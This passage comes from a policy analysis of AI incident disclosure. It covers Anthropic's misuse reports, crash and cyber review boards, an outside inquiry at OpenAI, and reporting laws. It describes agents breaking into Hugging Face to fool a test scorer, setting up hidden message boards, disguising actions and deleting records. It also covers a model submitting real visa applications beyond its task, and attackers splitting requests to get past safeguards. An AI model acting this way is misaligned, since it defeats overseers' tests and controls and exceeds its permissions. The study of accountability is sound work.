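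State-linked actors account for 21 cases, or 48%, but the figure depends on what counts as state-linked. Excluding the four biology cases whose only link is a state-backed grant, laboratory or programme lowers it to 17 cases, or 39%. Adding the Yemeni cell and three other actors with suspected but unstated links instead raises it to 25, or 57%. Another reader might classify several cases differently.

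The seven high-confidence commercial cases all come from one sentence that covers every distillation campaign. Anthropic gave a confidence level in only five of the other 37 cases, and even in those the level may cover only part of the attribution. In a case about recruiting Uyghur informants in Syria, Anthropic had low confidence that the operator was a contractor rather than a Chinese security agency, but stated without a confidence level that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government.

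Anthropic explains how it found the activity in all nine influence cases, because it promises to do so in that chapter, but in none of the ten surveillance cases. The omissions probably have more to do with how different teams write than with a motive. One of the two outside tips came from OpenAI and the other from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian mercenaries.

Anthropic stated a safeguard failure in four cases:

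- Claude refused to write a Chinese police report on potential troublemakers, then gave way when the user asked again and produced guidance that named ten private citizens to control. In a linked operation, it complied across many sessions.
- Its safeguards did not refuse many requests from two Iranian units for surveillance software.
- Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small tasks.
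- Its safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the Yemeni cell's requests for missile software.

In at least seven more cases, Anthropic described misuse getting past the model or a control but did not call it a failure. In the dating-app fraud, for example, Claude played invented women and men in conversations with at least 25,000 people. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but stayed in character.

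If Anthropic used state-backed attackers as an excuse, we would expect it to admit failures more often when the attackers were ordinary criminals. It admitted none in the four criminal cases and two in the 21 state-linked ones. This does not support that explanation, but four cases are a very weak test. If Anthropic admitted a failure in 10% of criminal cases, there would still be about a two-thirds chance of finding no admissions in four cases.

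### One company's chosen sample

The count includes only the notable cases that Anthropic chose to publish, but the report gives one partial denominator. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the study of 832 banned accounts, used a larger sample, but it included only accounts that the researchers knew enough about to classify. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out that skilled attackers may also be missing from Anthropic's data because they use other companies' models or run open models themselves. This would counteract the bias toward skilled attackers in published cases, and nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger.

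Journalists then choose which of the company's cases to cover. Basu's Axios article, *Anthropic report* (2026), listed five alarming cases. By the rules above, four are state-linked and the fifth is the Yemeni weapons cell. Someone who read only that article would learn nothing about the criminals or the dating apps, and might conclude that nearly all serious misuse comes from governments and armed groups.

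### Small attackers with a state's capabilities

The September report also contains a claim that does not fit a simple preference for state attackers. One heading reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic wrote that skill was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation, because AI now does the work that once required a well-funded team. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* led with this claim, while Axios used the same report for a story about hostile states.

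In one case, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. In another, two members of a Chinese-speaking group that attacked about 50 organisations were undergraduates. In the larger sample, Guru and colleagues scored each account for risk and found that the attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. The scores are Anthropic's own and measure how worrying a case is, not how much damage it did.

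The claim credits the model with much of the attackers' capability, whereas a company trying to avoid blame would be expected to play down the model's role. It would suit a company that wants to advertise a powerful model or argue for regulation, but a sincerely worried company would also publish it.

Anthropic did not consistently apply the claim that AI can make a small operator look like a government team. In one case, a Chinese defence writer used Claude to research American microwave weapons, and Anthropic concluded from the breadth and sophistication of the work that the writer had used "state-grade tradecraft". If the claim is true, polished research done with AI is weak evidence of a government's methods. The writer's description of their job, as editor of an internal defence publication, was better evidence of a state connection.

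Other details also help to separate advertising from alarm, with some suggesting one and some the other. A company advertising its model would have little reason to report what the model did badly or what the misuse led to. But Anthropic wrote that most of the influence campaigns' content drew little or no genuine engagement, that none of the cyberattacks depended on an entirely new technique, and that Claude's help to a bird flu researcher was mainly clerical.

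Some of Anthropic's other observations could serve as marketing. Its newest and strongest models, Fable and Mythos, appeared in only one case of misuse, a distillation campaign. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking abilities and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. When Claude refused requests about making the chikungunya virus more dangerous, the platform that sent them switched to a competitor's model. All of this may be true, and competitors could check some of it because Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI labs.

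Anthropic published indicators of compromise for five of the six cyber cases, but for none of the weapons, biology or distillation cases. It withheld details of the biologists to protect people it did not accuse of intending harm. Few outsiders besides other AI companies and cloud providers would have records to compare with distillation indicators, and Anthropic has said it shares indicators with those companies. But the public is least able to check the accusations that matter most to Anthropic's lobbying, including the new claim that Alibaba made 151 million exchanges between May and July. That is at least 122 million more than in the June letter, which covered partly different dates.

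The September report also contains material that would help a company win favor with security agencies. Anthropic wrote that AI providers would gain a view of real-world threats "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack", and it passed intelligence to the authorities about an Iran-linked effort to track American warships. Basu called the leading laboratories "unlikely intelligence agencies". A company seeking government contracts would welcome that description, but any company would have to alert the authorities if it found someone compiling targeting handbooks on warships, whatever its motives.

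Blame avoidance is a poor explanation for what the September report says about the attacker's skill and the model's role. It better explains what Anthropic says about safeguard failures, which it stated openly in only four of 44 cases. Either advertising or sincere alarm would explain most of the rest. Corrections might show which of the two is more likely, but most outside findings take longer than the three months since publication. Yahoo, for example, waited six months for the indictment that supported its claim.

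### Whether cynicism discourages disclosure

Forrester argued that security teams that dismiss these reports as marketing become complacent and miss evidence that only the model's provider has. Security companies seldom reveal their own breaches until forced to, so Forrester thought AI companies deserved some credit for coming forward. It also expected their openness to pressure other companies to do the same.

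Cynicism could weaken that pressure by making disclosure more expensive. In the earlier example, a company reported an event when it thought the chance of exposure was above 25%. If companies that report are mocked for advertising, and this raises the cost of reporting from $10 million to $12 million, the threshold rises to 30%, and companies with a 27% chance of exposure stay silent.

However, critics who ask for specific evidence give a company a reason to improve its next report, while critics who assume bad faith do not, because no report would satisfy them. After security researchers complained that the GTG-1002 report had no indicators, Anthropic included indicators for most of the hacking cases in its next threat report. Anthropic has not said that the criticism prompted the change, but the timing is consistent with that. Readers who accept every report at face value also do harm,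 because a company that gets full credit for a vague report has little reason to write a precise one.

### A study that could settle more

Researchers could test the motives by comparing threat reports from several laboratories with what outsiders later found. They would collect every case published by, say, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft over several years, and write down what they would expect to see under each motive before looking at the results. An assistant would summarise each case on a standard form, leaving out the names of the company, the model and the attacker's country. Two people who did not know which company wrote the case would separately rate the attacker's described skill, the model's role, the safeguard failures and the evidence. If they often disagreed, the researchers would clarify the definitions.

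A separate team, unaware of those ratings, would gather later findings from court records, regulators, victims and other security firms. The direction of the errors matters most, because honest mistakes should overstate the attacker's skill about as often as they understate it, while mistakes made to avoid blame should mostly overstate it. If these findings contradicted 20 reports and 15 or more of those had overstated the attacker's skill, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce such a result only about 2% of the time.

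To separate blame avoidance from the other motives, the researchers would also need to know how badly the company's safeguards had performed. Blame avoidance predicts that a company will describe the attacker as more skilled when its own lapse was worse, while advertising predicts no such link. This comparison is difficult because the company usually holds the evidence about the lapse.

The study would need many cases. If outsiders investigated one case in ten and contradicted the company's account in a third of those, the researchers would need about 600 published cases to find 20 contradictions. That is roughly 14 reports the size of Anthropic's. The investigated cases would also not be typical, since police and regulators choose them for their own reasons.

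A smaller study could start with operations that more than one organisation has already described. In July 2026, Microsoft described the method that the operators in one of Anthropic's Russian cases used to steal data from hotel guests. An Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company in the September report had appeared in a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories. The operators of the dating apps used several providers' models for different tasks, so each provider could publish what it saw. A provider avoiding blame would tend to give the larger role to the others' models, while one advertising its models would claim that role for its own.

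## Independent investigation

Researchers who compare published threat reports must wait for outsiders to find evidence, which doesn't happen in most cases. An independent investigation is an inquiry by people the company does not control who have access to its evidence. It gives the company less control over the account of what happened, but how much less depends on who opens the investigation, who can demand evidence, who writes the findings, and who can delay or cut them.

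### The transport safety model

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft, rail, road, ship and pipeline accidents. Under its procedural rules (NTSB, 2022), its directors can order an investigation without asking the airline or the manufacturer. Investigators can enter the site, copy records, question anyone with relevant knowledge and issue subpoenas (legal orders to produce evidence) that a federal court will enforce. After an accident, the aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and all its internal documents about the accident until the board releases them.

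The NTSB has about 400 employees and handles roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, it manages this workload by enlisting the organisations involved. For instance, an engine maker can become a "party" and lend engineers who understand the engine. It may not send lawyers and must, where possible, avoid sending anyone directly involved in the accident. Its engineers take instructions from the NTSB, which can expel a party that withholds information.

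The parties to an investigation check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis. They may propose a cause in writing, and the NTSB puts each proposal in a public file, so anyone can compare a company's explanation with the official one. The board members then decide on the final report in a public meeting, where the parties cannot speak to them.

The rules also require a company that is a party to an investigation to get the NTSB's approval before releasing information from it, so the company cannot use that information to publish its own account first. If the company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the NTSB the findings, including any that are legally privileged.

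In return, the company gets some protection. NTSB investigations are not meant to determine blame or liability, and the U.S. Code forbids using any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Bereaved families can still sue, but they have to prove fault with other evidence.

A lawyer writing for AOPA, an association of American pilots, complained that under the party system manufacturers routinely see the evidence and comment on it, while pilots and their families rarely can. A manufacturer that wanted to blame the pilot would therefore have an early chance to make its case.

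If the same rules had applied to the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic's engineers would have handed over the logs and explained how the filters worked, and independent investigators would have decided whether the company should have detected the group sooner.

### Microsoft and the stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people who used Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft attributed the intrusion to Storm-0558, a group it linked to China. That August the secretary of homeland security asked the Cyber Safety Review Board to examine the case. President Biden had ordered the board's creation in 2021, and it was loosely modelled on the NTSB.

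The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) accepted that the attackers were linked to the Chinese government. It also concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that a user had logged in. With it they could forge a valid login for almost any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But after a large outage that year, the company stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had neither an automatic replacement system nor an alert for old keys. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to open business and government accounts too.

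The board asked what would have happened without each of these errors. If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, the stolen one would have been useless by 2023. If it had fixed the flaw, the hackers could not have used the key to reach the State Department. The board also interviewed Google, Amazon and Oracle about their login systems, and found that at least one major provider already used each of the protections it recommended. Comparing companies this way is a practical test of whether an incident was preventable, because it is hard for a company to argue that a precaution is unreasonable when a competitor already takes it.

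Storm-0558's reputation counted against Microsoft, because a well-known and capable attacker is easier to foresee than an amateur, though harder to stop. Security firms had linked the group to a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security firm RSA. The board thought Microsoft should have rebuilt its login systems in response, as its competitors had done.

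The board also criticised what Microsoft had told the public. On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced that it had finished its technical investigation and that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, which had ended up on a less secure network. Microsoft later realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted to the board in November that the announcement was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions. When the board asked about its plans for a correction, Microsoft replied that describing them "would entail disclosure of attorney-client privileged information".

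Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed the post would have thought that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had taken the key, so it could not rule out another theft.

The board never found out how the hackers got the key either, because Microsoft had not kept the necessary logs. It could still judge the intrusion preventable, since an expired key would have been useless no matter how they got it. Microsoft was right about China's role, but that did not settle whether it should have stopped the attack. The evidence on that question came from Microsoft's own systems and those of its competitors.

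### A board without members

Microsoft cooperated fully with the Cyber Safety Review Board, though the board could not have forced it to. Jeff Greene led the team that drafted the order creating the board and later served on it. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025), he recommended a limited power to compel cooperation, partly because companies are less likely to resist when they know such a power exists. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to help, since the US government was one of the customers whose email it had failed to protect. An AI company with few government contracts might refuse to cooperate.

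Half the board's members were federal officials and seven came from the private sector, as its chair, Robert Silvers, told Lawfare. The private members brought expertise, but many had ties to the companies they might have to examine, and Greene reports that they often had to step aside. A member who works for a competitor of the company under review has the opposite conflict, since a harsh finding might help that member's employer.

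Companies also doubted that the board was separate from CISA, the cybersecurity agency through which it reported. In late 2024 the board began to review the Salt Typhoon intrusions, in which Chinese hackers had entered American telecoms networks. CISA was still helping the victims, and some feared that CISA would pass what they said to the board. Greene spent weeks assuring them that it would not. The board had published nothing on the case, but the prospect of its report had already made companies more guarded with CISA.

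The Trump administration dismissed the members in January 2025, before they could finish that review. It left the order that created the board in force, and an official told senators the next month that the Department of Homeland Security would reconstitute it "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The board was still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency all suffered outages within six days. Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that Microsoft had written its own account of what went wrong. The FAA was investigating alongside the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the sites involved.

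### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

An AI company has let outsiders examine an incident in some depth at least once. On July 29, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the method and its limits.

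Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps in an early draft, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. To check that set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant message board activity.

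The investigators could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed period began on June 26, but they saw only one transcript from before July 6. On that day OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software the agents had used for their messages, which erased the earlier ones. This was probably innocent, since OpenAI was repairing a security problem and did not yet know that agents would attack Hugging Face. Airlines, by contrast, are legally barred from clearing away wreckage after an accident.

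OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had recently proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question is fair, but OpenAI had an interest in the answer, because a flawed test would embarrass it less than a badly behaved model.

The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, whether OpenAI had investigated it properly, or whether the agents had behaved this way before. The inquiry could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

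OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and METR mentioned this in a footnote. METR did not mention that OpenAI's agents had been posting on a German wiki since May, which the public learned nine days later.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who opens the inquiry | The NTSB | The homeland security secretary, in the Microsoft case | OpenAI, by agreement |
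| Who can demand evidence | The NTSB, by subpoena | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who writes the findings | The NTSB | The board | METR and Redwood, after comments from OpenAI |
| Who can stop or cut them | The NTSB, which gives a company 10 days' notice before publishing its trade secrets | The administration ended one review by dismissing the members | OpenAI could cut anything not already public |

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis. These credits are a small conflict of interest, since they served only the investigation. METR's need for future access is a larger one. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders again. These concerns influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

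OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some context about how it had trained the main model. METR stated at the front of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts METR had marked. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but this is more useful than no assurance, because METR would damage its reputation if the statement were false.

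### Where the two accounts differ

Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's 37-page report covers the whole incident, while the outside investigators' 91 pages concentrate on one week. Only OpenAI's report describes the alerts that its staff received in June. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and others to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR did not see that report before publication, and checking it was not part of the agreement.

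The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder had described them, after OpenAI's first statement in July, as having broken in to steal the answers to the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the passwords that counted as correct answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for a way around that check.

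METR's timeline adds to the evidence against OpenAI's claim of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Agents were already using one improvised message board in late June, which the July 6 switch wiped. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, and within about 20 hours agents were communicating through a new board. Five hours later, an agent that did not know about that board set up another, which became the main one. The same behaviour arose repeatedly in two weeks, so it was hardly rare. METR did not draw this conclusion, which was outside the scope of its questions.

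The two accounts are harder to reconcile on how many of the test's tasks could be solved. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 22% of the tasks. METR cited an estimate by the test's designers that 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into by the intended route. Both figures could be right if models sometimes succeeded by a route the designers had not intended, but neither organisation explains the difference.

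Investigators of AI incidents also face problems that crash investigators do not. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised, though METR judged all of these to be small experiments. By July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had also gained enough control of OpenAI's systems to delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had deleted any but could not rule it out.

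There was so much evidence that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. METR warned that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Using a different developer's model would have been safer, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor.

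An outside review can help even before it starts, because a company preparing evidence for it has a strong reason to look more carefully. Anthropic found its January incident while preparing evidence for METR.

### Victims and outside researchers

Victims can check a company's account if they have their own records. The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion before Microsoft did, because the department had paid for a premium service with more detailed logs and had written its own alert. The Commerce Department had not bought that service. Microsoft first told Commerce that the hackers had entered on June 21, but logs later showed that they had been there since June 6. British investigators could not verify some of Microsoft's claims, because the British victims also lacked the detailed logs.

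The board recommended that cloud companies provide basic security logs to every customer at no extra charge. AI companies could similarly give business customers a full record of what a model did through their accounts. A customer whose API key had been stolen could then see the misuse and compare the record with the provider's version of events.

Victims such as Hugging Face may have their own failures to play down. But a victim's interests usually differ from the AI company's, so a detail both agree on is more credible.

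Outside researchers have no access to private records, but they may notice what a company has missed or played down. After Microsoft published its first statements in 2023, the security firm Wiz found that the stolen key could give access to many more kinds of application than Microsoft had reported. In the wiki case, public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses, and about half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, according to The Next Web. But anyone can choose such a name, and many other companies use that cloud. The way the accounts shared tactics and set up backup pages made an AI agent a more likely author, and OpenAI's admission confirmed this.

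### Whistleblowers

These outsiders can't easily find out whether a manager ignored an employee's warning or who decided to keep an incident quiet, but a whistleblower may know. Reuters, for example, relied on people inside OpenAI for its report on the wiki incident.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. They chose the cases at random from public lists of notable ones and spent 1.5 to 3 hours researching each. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. At least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and money played a part in 27% of cases, though rewards were rarely available. Half first complained inside their organisation, but by their final report more than 80% had gone outside it.

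Between 17 and 20 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the evidence on three was unclear), and whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half. The sample may exaggerate the risk because it includes only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, and people who report quietly and keep their jobs do not become well known. It also omits everyone who decided against reporting, perhaps for fear of retaliation.

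Beri and Baker recommend an office for AI whistleblowers that would accept anonymous tips, protect people from retaliation and pay them a share of any resulting penalty. US financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalty. But a company can usually exaggerate an attacker's skill or leave a safeguard failure out of a blog post without breaking the law. Unless the law requires truthful reports, an employee who exposes a misleading one may receive nothing, because there may be no penalty to share.

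A single employee may also see only part of an event or hold a grudge. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful when someone with access to the records can check what they say.

### Cost, secrecy and capture

Thorough investigations are expensive, and a body that examined every case of misuse would soon be overwhelmed. Anthropic alone banned at least 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year. The NTSB has engineers from the parties to an investigation do part of its work. The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews in three years. Greene thinks it should examine only incidents with very serious effects, and only if the government can learn something that private researchers cannot. By that standard, he thought the board should not have reviewed a hacking group that other researchers had already described.

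Companies also object that outsiders would expose their trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, replies that investigators already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets. The NTSB may publish confidential commercial information when needed to support a key finding. A compromise is possible, since METR's investigators read unredacted transcripts and published only extracts, but OpenAI decided how many extracts they could publish.

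Capture, in which investigators come to serve the interests of those they investigate, can happen without dishonesty. If companies choose when to invite outsiders, the outsiders' conclusions can be misleading even if each one is correct. Suppose companies could have prevented 50 of 100 incidents. They invite investigators to examine 30 of the incidents they could not have prevented but only 10 of those they could. The investigators will correctly find that 10 of their 40 cases, or 25%, were preventable, but the figure for all 100 incidents is 50%.

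Compulsory investigation would remove that bias but might encourage companies to write less down. Lawyers already discourage written reports after data breaches, and requiring companies to hand over their internal reviews would give them a reason not to conduct any. Barring the final report from use in lawsuits would reduce this risk but not remove it, because customers and regulators would still read the report. AI companies do have transcripts, which accumulate without anyone having to write a report, but each company decides how long to keep them.

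The Cyber Safety Review Board treated missing records as a failing in themselves. It criticised Microsoft for lacking the logs that would have shown how the key was stolen, and recommended that cloud companies keep such logs for at least two years after a key expires. If investigators always treated missing records this way, a company would gain less from keeping poor ones.

Greene argues that a review should not begin until the victims have contained the attack, because an earlier one would distract the people trying to stop it. But METR thinks it very valuable to bring in independent researchers early. A duty to preserve evidence, like the one that applies to aircraft, would partly satisfy both. The company would have to copy its transcripts and logs as soon as it discovered an incident, and investigators could interview staff later.

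### Reviewers inside the laboratories

Some proposals would put outsiders in place before anything goes wrong. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants the US government to require "embedded independent reviewers" at AI companies immediately, while a commission spends six months working out broader rules. Baird does not specify who would employ the reviewers or what they could see. Under METR's narrower proposal, AI companies would log every incident in which a model misbehaves, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

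Congress is also considering official investigators. Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to examine AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, 2026). A bipartisan bill for a review board covering both cybersecurity and AI followed in November (DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series*, 2026). In December, House Democrats signalled that they planned their own investigations of AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, which the Cyber Safety Review Board could not. But their members are politicians who gain from assigning blame, as the Australian minister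 did in the Optus case.

Reviewers inside a company would have an advantage over any board because they could see warnings that never led to a public incident. A reviewer at OpenAI in June 2026 could have read the alert about the hacking test and asked why the test was continuing. Internal reviewers could also count near misses, which investigators who arrive after a disaster never see.

Reviewers based inside the company would be more exposed to capture, however, because they would work beside the same staff every day and might rely on the company for access and computing. To stay independent, they would need an outside employer, a fixed term that the company could not cut short, and the right to see incident logs without asking for each one. They would also need to report to someone outside the company. OpenAI's staff already knew about the June alert, so a reviewer who could report it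 only to OpenAI would have told the company nothing new.

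## Mandatory reporting and what a report must contain

A reviewer inside an AI company can take a warning outside the company only if an official is responsible for receiving it. California and the European Union already require AI developers to report certain incidents, New York will do so from January 2027, and a bill in Congress would set a national rule. The public has so far learned very little from these requirements. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research institute that studies AI policy, traces what the public knows about recent incidents to independent researchers, voluntary disclosures by AI companies, victims of break-ins and government evaluators.

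### The rules in force and pending

Each set of rules has a reporting threshold, the level of harm or risk above which a company must report. The thresholds matter more than the deadlines, because no deadline applies to an event below the threshold.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | "Critical safety incident", in most cases only if it does actual harm | 15 days; 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or a similar authority for the 24-hour notice | Yearly anonymised totals | $1 million per violation |
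| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Largely the same | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Company need not publish | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for most other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office | Company need not publish | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger |
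| FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress | Loss of control, theft of model weights or certain deception by a model, even without harm; catastrophic harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | New Under Secretary of Commerce; police for the 24-hour notice | Yearly anonymised totals, sent to Congress | $1 million per violation per day |
| Federal process begun in October 2026 | "Control incidents" and near misses | "Immediately", according to the White House | Three federal agencies | Not settled | None in the voluntary guidance |

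California's law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which few have done. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes harm such as an injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but a California Legislature analysis describes those as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. No harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside any test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

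New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the act adopts some of California's key definitions but sets a much shorter deadline. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, the state's attorney general can also sue large developers for false statements, but private individuals cannot sue under the act.

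*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) sets out the EU's two reporting channels. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report under Article 73 of the AI Act, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives the details.

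The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, then pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September and for new language on containing models. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

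The bill would also override state rules on incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California and New York laws and a similar Illinois law as targets. Overriding them could remove some protection against slanted accounts, because the bill's ban on misleading statements covers the reports that companies publish with new models but not their incident reports. Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something important, but a company can mislead through emphasis and omission without lying.

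### Testing the rules on real events

The table below applies the definitions to four events. In the Hugging Face row, the first two entries record what happened. The other entries are interpretations of the definitions, and officials might interpret them differently.

| Event | California | EU code | FRONTIER Act | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's spying campaign, 2025 | No; the law was also not yet in force | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No | No, because people directed the model |
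| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | No, officials said | OpenAI notified the EU | Probably, as loss of control | Yes |
| Claude's visa applications, May to August 2026 | No | Probably not | Arguable | Yes |
| OpenAI's ban of the future Tumbler Ridge shooter, June 2025 | No | No | No | No |

California's definition of a reportable loss of control requires an injury, so it does not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which models got out of OpenAI's control but injured nobody. The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement but does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that agents that escape a test environment are still under control if staff can switch them off.

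Hoefer (2026) describes the visa case in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks the event looks much like a "control incident" under federal guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published in October. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company.

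The guidance leaves out cases caused mainly by a hostile person, such as someone feeding the agent hidden instructions. It therefore does not cover misuse, and the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would cover misuse only if it caused a catastrophe. Companies' disclosure of nearly all the cases in their threat reports would remain voluntary, including those with the most prominent claims about state-backed attackers. The White House task force that demanded immediate disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force, is looking at a wider range of events, including hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules). It has put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a process for reporting them.

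Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran a similar, larger test in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention and applied them to ten cases. GTG-1002 qualified immediately. The researchers rejected an event's novelty and the attacker's intent as criteria, partly because officials can rarely establish intent early on. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report outbreaks of certain diseases, whether natural or deliberate. A company reporting under criteria like these would gain nothing at the first stage by calling its attacker unprecedented or state-backed.

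The researchers dismissed the Tumbler Ridge case because they judged that the AI system might have helped detect the danger but did not help cause it. Such classifications depend on the evidence the company has released, and the researchers were assessing what was public by April 2026. The conversations that Mark Follman later published, in which ChatGPT appeared to coach the shooter, might have changed their answer.

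### When the clock starts

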